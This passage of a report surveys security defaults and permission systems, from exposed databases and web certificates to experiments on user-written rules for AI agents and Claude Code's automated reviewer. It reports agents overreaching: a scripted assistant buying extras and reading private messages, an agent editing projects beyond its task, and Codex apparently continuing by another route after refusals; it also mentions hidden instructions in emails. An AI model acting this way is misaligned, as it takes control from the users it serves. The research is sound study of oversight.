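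The percentages apply only to buckets that the researchers could find. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratosphere* that earlier studies largely underestimated the problem because they concentrated on simple names. An older count by Rapid7, described in ITPro's *AWS S3 problems*, found that 1,951 of 12,328 buckets, or 15.8%, were public. Buckets were already private by default when Rapid7 and Continella did their counts, yet each found that roughly one in seven was public.

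### Block Public Access

In November 2018 Amazon added a control called Block Public Access, which a customer can apply to one bucket or a whole account. Two of its four switches reject new public permissions, one for access control lists and one for policies, and the other two cancel the effect of public permissions that already exist. With all four on, a bucket stays private even if its owner mistakenly grants access to everyone, because making it public also takes a separate decision to change these settings.

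The control was optional at first. Amazon's web console preselected it for new buckets, but customers who created buckets through scripts or other software had to turn it on themselves. In April 2023 Amazon began turning the control on and the older user lists off by default for all new buckets.

Existing buckets kept their settings. Amazon runs S3 itself, so it could have closed every public bucket at once, whereas MongoDB's maker has no access to the copies on other people's servers. But closing the buckets would have broken working websites, and Continella and colleagues had found 5,196 websites that loaded material from S3 on their home pages. Amazon relied on warnings instead, including emails to the owners of public buckets in July 2017 and a "Public" label in the console. These warnings work only if the owner reads them and knows what to do.

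The 2018 measurements show how common public buckets were before Block Public Access, but they can't show how much it helped. A fair test would compare similar customers' buckets created just before and just after April 2023. Outsiders can't normally see a bucket's creation date, so Amazon is best placed to make that comparison.

### Professionals make the same mistakes

The people who exposed these databases and buckets were often professionals. In *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) asked professional system operators how such errors happen, interviewing six and then surveying 221 others in the summer of 2017.

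In the survey, 170 operators (76.9%) said they had misconfigured a system in a way that affected security. When the researchers showed them a list of specific mistakes, the number rose to 196 (88.7%). On average, operators had made more than four of the twelve kinds of mistake listed. Only 68 (30.8%) said one of their mistakes had led to a security incident, so most had little feedback to learn from.

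Operators most often blamed a lack of knowledge (79%), sole responsibility for a system (77%), a lack of experience (76%) and insufficient quality checks (73%). The system-related cause they chose most often was the use of defaults, which the interviewees had rarely mentioned. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that people are embarrassed to admit leaving a default in place. One interviewee, a database team leader, said of new systems that "getting it working is usually more important" than finding out which switches make them secure. Another, who had received very little training, misconfigured a firewall early in his career and exposed many internal hospital systems.

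The respondents volunteered, and nearly half worked in Germany, so the percentages may not hold for operators elsewhere. The operators also explained the causes themselves, and nobody checked their explanations against actual incidents. Still, people have little reason to invent their own mistakes, and the admissions alone undermine the idea that professional deployers can do without safe defaults. A florist installing an agent has sole responsibility, no quality checks and none of the operators' training.

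### How safe defaults fail

A safe default often fails because people have to turn it off before the product can do what they need. MongoDB's local-only setting suits a small website that runs on the same machine as its database, but the owner of a larger service has to change it. The owner then makes the dangerous choice under time pressure, and usually looks for instructions online.

Those instructions may explain only how to remove the protection. dbaplus Community's *MongoDB 3.6 RC3 Release Highlights & Common Pitfalls Explained* warns that the new local-only default "can cause startup delays if not adjusted" and offers three ways to open the database to every network. An operator interviewed by Dietrich and colleagues described a similar case, a command that gives every user full access to a set of files. He said nobody with enough experience would use it, but "it's written on the Internet."

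Container images spread unsafe settings even more easily, because the person who downloads one may never see the configuration. Over three months, Morag found 763 images on Docker Hub, a public image library, that started MongoDB accepting network connections without a password. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. The database is exposed only if the user also opens its port to the outside, which Morag describes as a common step.

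Old versions are a harder problem to fix. Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, began requiring authentication by default with version 8.0 in February 2022. Van Liebergen and colleagues examined 40,663 Elasticsearch servers that attackers had held to ransom between 2021 and 2024, and 89% ran a version older than 8.0. The other 11% had the safer default, so their owners had probably weakened it.

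The same researchers estimate that only 7.6% of Elasticsearch servers had moved to version 8, and blame slow adoption for most of the attacks. That estimate is probably too low. They sampled about 6,000 servers but could see the version of only about 1,000. The version is normally not visible to outsiders when a server requires a password, so they would have missed many of the upgraded servers that required one.

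Some makers supply a protection but leave the owner to turn it on. Since 2010, MySQL has included a script that secures a new installation, and 98% of the MySQL servers in the ransom data ran a version with the script. But it doesn't run automatically, so it doesn't protect owners who have never heard of it.

### What before-and-after counts can show

A new default mainly affects new installations, so the total number of exposed systems can rise even when the default works well. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 30% of 100,000 old installations are open, and that after the maker ships a safer version, only 3% of the next 100,000 are. The total rises from 30,000 to 33,000, even though each new owner's risk has fallen by 90%. Shodan's higher count in December 2015 is therefore weak evidence that the safer packages had failed.

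Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to defaults. In *A One-Year Perspective on Exposed In-memory Key-Value Stores*, Fiebig, Feldmann and Petschick used daily scans from February 2015 onward to track exposed copies of two other data-storage programs, Redis and memcached. Exposed copies of Redis increased by about 62 a day until November, when the press reported a demonstration of how to take over a server through an open copy. The number then fell by 30,575 in two months, before rising again from January at 109 a day. Someone who compared only October with December might have attributed the drop to any change Redis's developers had released in between. For memcached, changes at two hosting companies explained most of the sudden jumps, one of which added 40,327 exposed copies in about two days.

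The effect of MongoDB's new default is also hard to separate from other causes. Version 3.6 appeared less than a year after attackers had wiped tens of thousands of databases and made the danger widely known. Some victims would have added passwords or shut their servers down whatever MongoDB did, and others moved to hosted databases that require a login. The 91% fall since 2015 combines all these effects.

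The years between versions 2.6 and 3.6 offered a better test, because MongoDB then came in Linux packages that were closed by default and in other builds that were open. A scan that counted exposed databases by type of installation, and compared each count with the number of people using that type, would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the default. Shodan's published figures divide exposed databases by version, hosting company and database name, but not by type of installation.

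## Encrypted email and web certificates: teaching, warning and automating

MongoDB's maker could close new databases by changing one setting for all of them. Encryption is harder to set up in advance, because each person or website needs its own keys, and other people need a way to tell whose keys they are. Most people handle this work badly, so software makers have tried teaching them to do it, warning them when it has gone wrong, and having a program do it instead. All three approaches are among the best-studied cases in usable security, the field that examines how people use security tools.

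### Teaching: encrypted email

The program PGP encrypts email using pairs of keys. Anyone can lock a message with a person's public key, but only that person's private key unlocks it, so a sender needs the recipient's public key. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary people could work this out from PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface and marketing that promised to make cryptography accessible to novices.

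They recruited twelve people who used email regularly and had at least some college education. Before the test, none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played a campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. Participants had 90 minutes and could use the manuals. An experimenter posing as the colleagues answered their questions by email and told them when a message was unreadable.

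Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't open it, and just two of those seven corrected the mistake in time. Another participant generated new keys for his colleagues. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

All three leaks happened while people were exploring the program to see how it worked. Most of us learn software this way, but Whitten and Tygar point out that it is a bad way to learn security. Once a secret has gone out unprotected, even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker hasn't read it. People also sit down to send email, not to manage keys, so they put off learning and hope that the protection is working.

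Better tools did not obviously solve the problem. More than fifteen years later, researchers ran a similar test on Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside webmail. BuzzFeed News reported that nine pairs of participants failed and only one of those pairs got as far as exchanging public keys. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called."

### Trained people and web certificates

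These were short tests of beginners, so they are weak evidence of what proper training could achieve. People who run websites provide a better test. A site whose address begins with "https" encrypts its traffic and needs a certificate to do so. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, confirms that a public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as example.com.

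Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, gave 28 students two hours to set up HTTPS on Apache, a widely used web server program. The students had completed university security courses and scored highest on an entry quiz, and 17 had experience as system administrators. The researchers asked for a setup secure enough to pass an audit, then graded the results with a standard online test. Four students earned an A, and four had no valid setup when time ran out. Most of the others got a B.

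The students visited an average of 60 websites each, and many of the instructions they found were outdated or contradictory. Those who got as far as choosing encryption methods copied a list from the web without questioning it, because they didn't know enough to judge it. The researchers also interviewed seven professional security auditors, who said they often found weak setups in companies. The auditors wanted servers to encrypt by default, so that an administrator would have to turn encryption off deliberately.

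### Warning: the browser steps in

When a certificate has expired or names the wrong site, the browser usually can't tell whether an administrator made a mistake or an attacker is impersonating the site, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports what users did after 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox, based on data from people who had agreed to share it.

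| Reason for the warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Site suspected of spreading malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site suspected of phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two rows contradict what had been a common assumption among security experts, that users ignore warnings. Chrome's certificate warning did much worse, partly for reasons unrelated to its wording. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its figure excludes cases in which users might have been more careful. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

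False alarms are probably a large part of the problem. *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that badly configured servers cause 15,400 false certificate warnings for every real one. At that rate, a user who clicks through a warning is almost always right to do so, but can't easily recognise the exception. The mistakes that Krombholz and colleagues watched administrators make therefore also make users less attentive to warnings.

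Akhawe and Felt saw signs of this fatigue in Chrome. Users clicked through the most common kind of certificate error faster and more often than they did for expired certificates (81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4%). They clicked the "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

Technical skill didn't clearly help either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, continued past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel safer than they are. However, the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and nobody measured the users' skill directly.

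### Steering people who don't understand

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They wanted users to understand the danger or, failing that, to stay away from the site. They cut the technical terms and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh. They compared the new text with the warnings of four browsers in short surveys, which drew 7,537 responses. People who read the new text were slightly better at identifying the source of the threat, but understanding remained poor for every version.

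The visual changes worked much better. The safe choice became a bright blue button, the style Google uses for a page's main action. The unsafe choice became a plain grey link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design. Someone who doesn't read or understand the warning will tend to press the prominent button, which is the safe choice.

In a field experiment, 30.9% of users heeded the old warning and 58.3% heeded the successful redesign, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. 32.1% heeded another new version. In her talk slides, Felt summed up the result as "Opinionated design works where text fails". After Google released the successful redesign to everyone, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

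That is a large gain for a change of layout, but 38% still continued. The method also requires the designer to know the safe answer in advance. With a bad certificate, leaving the site is nearly always safe, and the user loses only the visit. An agent's permission prompt has no comparable default, because a user who always refuses gets no work done.

### Automating: how Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

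Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe how they built it and the process it replaced. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year, single-domain certificate. The buyer had to generate keys with obscure commands, prove control of the domain by hand, install the certificate and repeat all this when it expired. Owners let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

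Let's Encrypt replaced most of these steps with ACME, a protocol through which a program on the website's server deals directly with the certificate authority. Certbot, a free program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is one of many that use it. The process runs as follows:

1. The site's owner installs Certbot and tells it which domain names the certificate should cover.
2. Certbot generates a pair of keys and prepares a request containing the public key and the domain names.
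3. Let's Encrypt sends a challenge, for example to place a particular file at a particular address on the site. Only someone who controls the site can do this, and Certbot does it for the owner.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for the file over the internet. If the file is there, it signs the certificate and returns it.
5. Certbot installs the certificate and turns on encryption, using settings that experts have chosen.
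6. Before the certificate expires, after 90 days, the software goes through the process again without the owner.

Nobody at Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate outside this process, so an impostor can't persuade an employee to issue one. But full automation also limits what the certificate proves. Some authorities also sell certificates for which employees check an organisation's registration documents, while Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain. A fraudster who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address can therefore get a certificate for it.

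Tiefenau and colleagues tested how much less skill this requires by asking 31 computer science students to set up HTTPS twice, once by hand with a traditional certificate authority and once with Certbot, in varying order. Sixteen students (52%) succeeded by hand, and 28 (90%) succeeded with Certbot. All 16 who succeeded by hand also succeeded with Certbot, and their median time was 65 minutes by hand and 18 with Certbot.

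| Web servers the student had set up before | Students | Succeeded by hand | Succeeded with Certbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| 1 to 5 | 18 | 9 (50%) | 17 (94%) |
| 6 or more | 7 | 6 (86%) | 7 (100%) |

If we count failure as the harm, the competence gap between the most and least experienced students fell from 69 percentage points to 33. The groups are too small for these numbers to be precise. Practice does seem to work, since six of the seven experienced students succeeded by hand, but a florist who sets up a website or an agent only once won't get that practice.

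Contrary to the researchers' expectations, students had little trouble with the cryptography itself. Most failures in manual setup came from Apache's configuration files and file permissions, and Certbot helped mainly because it handled those steps too. An automated system that covered only the parts experts consider difficult would not have prevented most of the failures. Early users of Let's Encrypt had similar problems. Tiefenau and colleagues cite a study which found that only half the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate were using a valid one on the standard port.

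### The growth of encrypted traffic

ISRG (2019), which runs Let's Encrypt, reported that the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 39% to over 80% worldwide in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates. According to Aas and colleagues, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019, and had more valid certificates than all other certificate authorities combined.

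Automation wasn't the only reason HTTPS use grew. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017) describes a long campaign by security engineers, researchers and browser makers that included outreach, tools for developers and changes to browsers. Let's Encrypt also made certificates free at the same time as it automated the work, so the two effects can't be separated in the totals. One authority had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, yet most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. This suggests that price may not have been the only barrier, although that authority charged site owners to cancel a certificate. The experiment by Tiefenau and colleagues is better evidence for the effect of automation itself, because both methods were free for the students.

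The industry is now making manual renewal impractical. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. SC Magazine UK's *Browser Certificates See Overhaul, 47 Day Lifespans by 2029* (2025) reports a vote of 25 to none. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and Hicks, in *47 day certificates*, lists the next steps as 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then an authority will be able to reuse a domain check for only 10 days, so nearly every renewal will need new proof of control over the domain.

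An owner will then have to renew about eight times a year. DigiCert, which sells certificates, says this makes automation essential. Let's Encrypt chose its 90-day limit partly to encourage automation. Aas and colleagues expected that few people would want to renew by hand every quarter, and they add that a short life limits the damage if someone steals a key. The drawback is that owners have less time to notice when the automation breaks. If renewal of a 47-day certificate fails unnoticed, visitors will see browser warnings within weeks.

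### Why automation could replace skill

Automation worked here because the right outcome was the same for nearly everyone and a machine could check it. Almost every site owner wants a valid certificate for their own domain, and experts broadly agree on safe settings. To check the outcome, a machine only has to test whether the file is at the required address.

A weakness in Certbot supports the first condition. Many sites can be reached at both example.com and www.example.com, and a certificate that covers only one of them triggers a warning for visitors to the other. Certbot left the choice of names to the owner without mentioning the second form. Thirteen students who used Certbot covered only one name, compared with four who worked by hand from instructions that gave both names as an example. The difference was not statistically significant, but it arose at the one step in Certbot that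 depended on what the owner wanted.

Whitten and Tygar anticipated this limit in 1999. They wrote that automation might secure a channel between two computers but could not decide which files a user wants to share. Only the user knows that, so software has little to check the setting against. Tiefenau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about company firewalls, where the correct rules depend on what each administrator is trying to do.

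Agent permissions are a mixture, as some examples from the florist's assistant show.

| | A machine can check it | A machine can't reliably check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly everyone wants the same** | A gateway open to the internet requires a strong password | The agent ignores instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email |
| **People want different things** | The agent spends no more than $50 a week, or writes only to existing customers | The agent never promises a discount, or deletes old newsletters but keeps anything important |

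The work in the top left cell is like setting up web certificates, and makers have no good reason to leave it to the deployer. OpenClaw's automatic token is an example, because generating it requires no information about the owner.

Hidden instructions meet only the first condition. No florist wants her assistant to obey a stranger's email, but software has no test, like checking for the file at a known address, that would settle whether a sentence is an attack. A maker can therefore turn on a filter for everyone but can't promise that it works.

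A program can perfectly enforce a spending cap or a list of approved recipients, but the deployer still has to choose them, and the right choice depends on her circumstances. A limit of $50 a week might suit a florist in March but stop her from buying stock before Valentine's Day.

People's wishes may differ less than this suggests. Most florists who want their mail sorted probably want much the same thing, and the variation shrinks further once the task is known. Software that computes permissions from the task is built on that hope. Still, no warning appears when someone grants an agent too much access, as one does in a browser when a certificate doesn't match the site.

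## An experiment in which people set the rules for an assistant

If only the user knows which permissions are right, the obvious remedy is to let users write the rules, as Michael and Roesner argue.

People differ in what they would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which of their data it could share with which apps. The standard deviation of a group's answers is about 0.5 when half would share something and half would refuse. It was 0.498 for account credentials and 0.478 for bank account details, but only 0.125 for music listening history. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices, uses the same data to argue that permissions should be set per person and per situation, because someone may share their location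 with one app but not another.

To know what a particular customer wants, a maker apparently has to ask. Wu and colleagues built a program that predicted people's firm answers ("always share" or "never share") with 85.1% accuracy when given their earlier answers. When given only facts such as their age, education and attitude to privacy, it was 66.9% accurate. Always guessing "share" would have been 69.3% accurate, because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions.

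### The simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are safer when they set an assistant's permissions in advance. The 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry, and each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. They all supervised the same scripted assistant through one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans.

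The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain description of each action they had to decide on, including any amount or recipient, but not Yan's labels.

The approval group (34 people) had to allow or deny every action. In the reviewer group (44 people), a language model had already judged the actions. It allowed eight and left ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide.

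The rules group (35 people) began by setting one rule for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could let the assistant go ahead, make it ask first, or forbid the action. No option was preselected. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

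### What got through

| | Approval group | Reviewer group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. Their rules blocked 97 of 245 cases of overreach (seven cases for each of 35 people). Most required actions went ahead in every group, so the other two groups did not do better by refusing everything.

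After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means the rules group let through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person, with an interval from roughly half an action to more than two. The gap between the rules group and the reviewer group was 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8), and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

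The rules spared each person about seven prompts compared with approving everything. But they took time to write, and the total time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a permission prompt appears.

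Of the 245 cases of overreach, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them (66.8%). So of the 148 cases that went ahead, people had approved nearly 90% at a prompt.

| Overreach action | Approved in approval group | Approved in reviewer group | Approved in rules group, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
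| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |

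The last column exaggerates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" received no prompt and aren't counted in it. But this doesn't explain the whole gap with the approval group. Even if all four people who weren't asked about the insurance had forbidden spending, 19 of 35 (54%) would still have bought it, compared with 35% of the approval group. The experiment can't show why, but perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger.

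So many people chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. For spending, "never" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But the only two actions in the private information category were both overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the person wanted, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not know in advance which requests would come.

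People also hesitated when their preferences seemed clear. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" to both questions or "allow" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of those cases. The prompts weakened preferences further. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example of an action later received a prompt about that action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

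### One request in three groups

In the afternoon, the assistant tries to read the user's recent bank transactions to help with a budget for the trip. The day's goals don't require this.

Everyone in the approval group received a prompt about the request, and 12 of 34 (35%) allowed it. In the reviewer group, the model compared the request with the participant's task. It correctly flagged the request, but its only response was to ask the participant to decide, and 18 of 44 (41%) allowed it.

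In the rules group, the outcome depended on each person's rule for private information. Ten people had chosen "never", so the assistant could not read their transactions. Two had chosen "allow", so it read theirs without asking. The other 23 received a prompt, and 15 approved. The assistant therefore read the transactions of 17 of the 35 people (49%).

"Never" worked for everyone who chose it, but people can't always choose it. The florist can't forbid her assistant to read private information, because its job is to read her mail. She would lose little by forbidding it to delete anything. She would have to work out for herself which actions she could forbid, and then judge every request the assistant sent her under her "ask" rules.

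### Why every group felt in control

Afterwards, participants rated how much in control they had felt, how much effort the process took, how well they understood their decisions, how unsure they were, and whether they would use such a system. The rules group's ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

A likely reason is that all three designs gave people the final decision on most or all of the overreach. Being asked makes people feel in control, even if they never refuse. The simulation also gave participants little reason to doubt their choices. It reported whether each action had gone ahead, but not whether the action went beyond the request, and nothing bad happened afterwards. Participants gave their ratings before they saw the full list of what the assistant had done.

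A commercial product can create the same feeling while offering less control than it seems to. When Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they could not find a way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder, short of uninstalling it. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action that needed permission, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without offering any permission settings.

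### How much weight the experiment can bear

The largest limitation is that participants had nothing at stake. The bank account was imaginary, and people might let an assistant read a fictional account but not their own. They might also be less careful in real life, after months of prompts instead of 18. The simulation can't show which effect is stronger.

Another concern is that Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people from the first round, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approval group and 19.0 points less than the reviewer group. But that round left only 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, which would be rare if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. If more people gave up when they had to write rules, those who stayed may not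 have been typical.

Yan is the study's only author and used AI tools to help write the analysis code. Yan registered the main outcomes and exclusions in advance and released the data, which limits the room for analysis choices that favor a particular result. However, the explanation for the weak protection comes from an exploratory analysis of how people used their rules.

Participants might also disagree about what counts as overreach. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many travellers would consider it helpful. The pattern is the same without that call. Of the other six actions, the approval group blocked 68%, the reviewer group 60%, and the rules group between 44% and 46%, depending on how four people's fixed rules treated the call.

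A deeper objection is that someone who approves a lounge pass may simply want one. The rules group did not do reliably worse than the reviewer group when measured against the preferences people had stated beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that "ask" rules fail to hold an agent to its original task, but not that people regretted the results.

The groups also differed in several ways, including when people decided and how many prompts they saw. Yan compared three complete designs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It can't measure a competence gap either, because it included no software professionals.

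### Matching tools to rules

In the simulation, Yan had decided by hand which rule applied to each action. A real product has to determine this automatically, because a tool's technical name may not show that it spends money or deletes files.

Yan built a program that does this for tools connected through MCP. A language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs and labels what the tool can do, and the program then applies the user's rule. Yan tested it on 120 tools that three people had labelled independently, and deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Under a "never" rule, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and stopped 4% of the others.

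The program can ask the user when the model isn't confident about a label. This reduced the share that could pass without review from 14% to 11%, but it raised the share of harmless tools that caused an interruption from 4% to 7%. It didn't help more because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five received different action labels across runs.

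All these tools had ordinary descriptions. A malicious developer could describe a tool that deletes files as one that tidies them, so the florist's "never delete" rule would depend on the developer's honesty. Yan did not test for such misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security barrier on its own.

### Android permissions in 2012

Phone makers faced a similar problem years earlier. Before installing an app, Android users saw a list of the permissions it requested and had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others installing apps.

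In both studies, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Ten of the 24 people in the laboratory study did not know the list existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Broad headings misled many of them. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". Of those asked about it, 35% knew that it let the app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

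Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of technical resources and that Google cut its list of more than 100 permissions to a number people could remember. They advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until users understood permissions better. Yan's four categories follow the first two recommendations closely, and most people presumably understand "spend money". But the rules group put off most decisions, so clearer wording solves only part of the problem.

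Android later moved its permission prompts to the moment an app needs the permission. In *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) found that 157 people accepted 84% of these requests over six weeks. Many of the requests were probably reasonable, so accepting them wasn't necessarily careless.

People are somewhat selective about which permission requests they grant when the phone and the data are their own. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny a request they didn't expect. They denied 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one. The effect of explanations is worrying for agents, because a language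 model can write a plausible explanation for almost any action. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many explanations were wrong.

### How software practitioners decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

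Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while about a third said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request "defeats the point of being faster". Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code.

Practitioners do adjust their attention to the risk. 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. Many also have firm limits, at least in principle:

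| Kind of access | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full control of the system | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

By comparison, only 10 of Yan's 35 rule-writers (29%) chose "never" for private information. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the practitioners were describing what they would do, while Yan's participants had to set a rule and live with it for a simulated day. Yan's participants also showed that people who say "never" can easily end up giving approval. The practitioners volunteered for the survey, and nobody observed their decisions.

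Some practitioners' accounts also show that correct permissions don't always prevent an agent from overreaching. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

### Making rules more decisive

Yan suggests that before people choose a rule, they see examples of the decisions it would refer back to them. Software could also propose narrower rules based on their earlier decisions. If the florist has repeatedly approved messages to her bookkeeper, for example, the assistant could offer to send those automatically and keep asking about new recipients. For actions she can undo, it could show a short countdown during which she can cancel.

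The second idea depends on why users gave their past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so software that learns from them could turn a tired user's habits into permanent permissions. Yan would have the user confirm each proposed rule, which helps only if the user reads that prompt more carefully than the earlier approval requests.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One of the practitioners denied several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then saw it continue by another route and couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. If the florist stops her assistant from opening her customer list, she may mean only that it should leave that file alone, or that it should not collect her customers'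 addresses from anywhere, including her old emails.

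## Claude Code: an automated reviewer in place of the user

Permission rules and permission prompts both rely on a person who pays attention. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands in a software project on the developer's computer. When it first came out, it asked for permission before most edits and commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer, called auto mode, the default instead.

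### Why Anthropic replaced the prompts

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude Code outlines what it proposes to do. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't establish this. Most prompts presumably concern harmless commands, which a careful user would approve too, and people may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. The settings users chose are better evidence. Users started 25% of interactive sessions with all prompts off, and 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. Many had also written rules that let the agent run any Python script without asking, and a script can do nearly anything the user can.

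People had switched off a cautious default that got in the way of their work, as others had with MongoDB's local-only setting. So without an automated reviewer, a quarter of sessions would have run with no check.

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an experimental option. Its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions (Hall 2026, *PSA*), though people who had already chosen another default kept it. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

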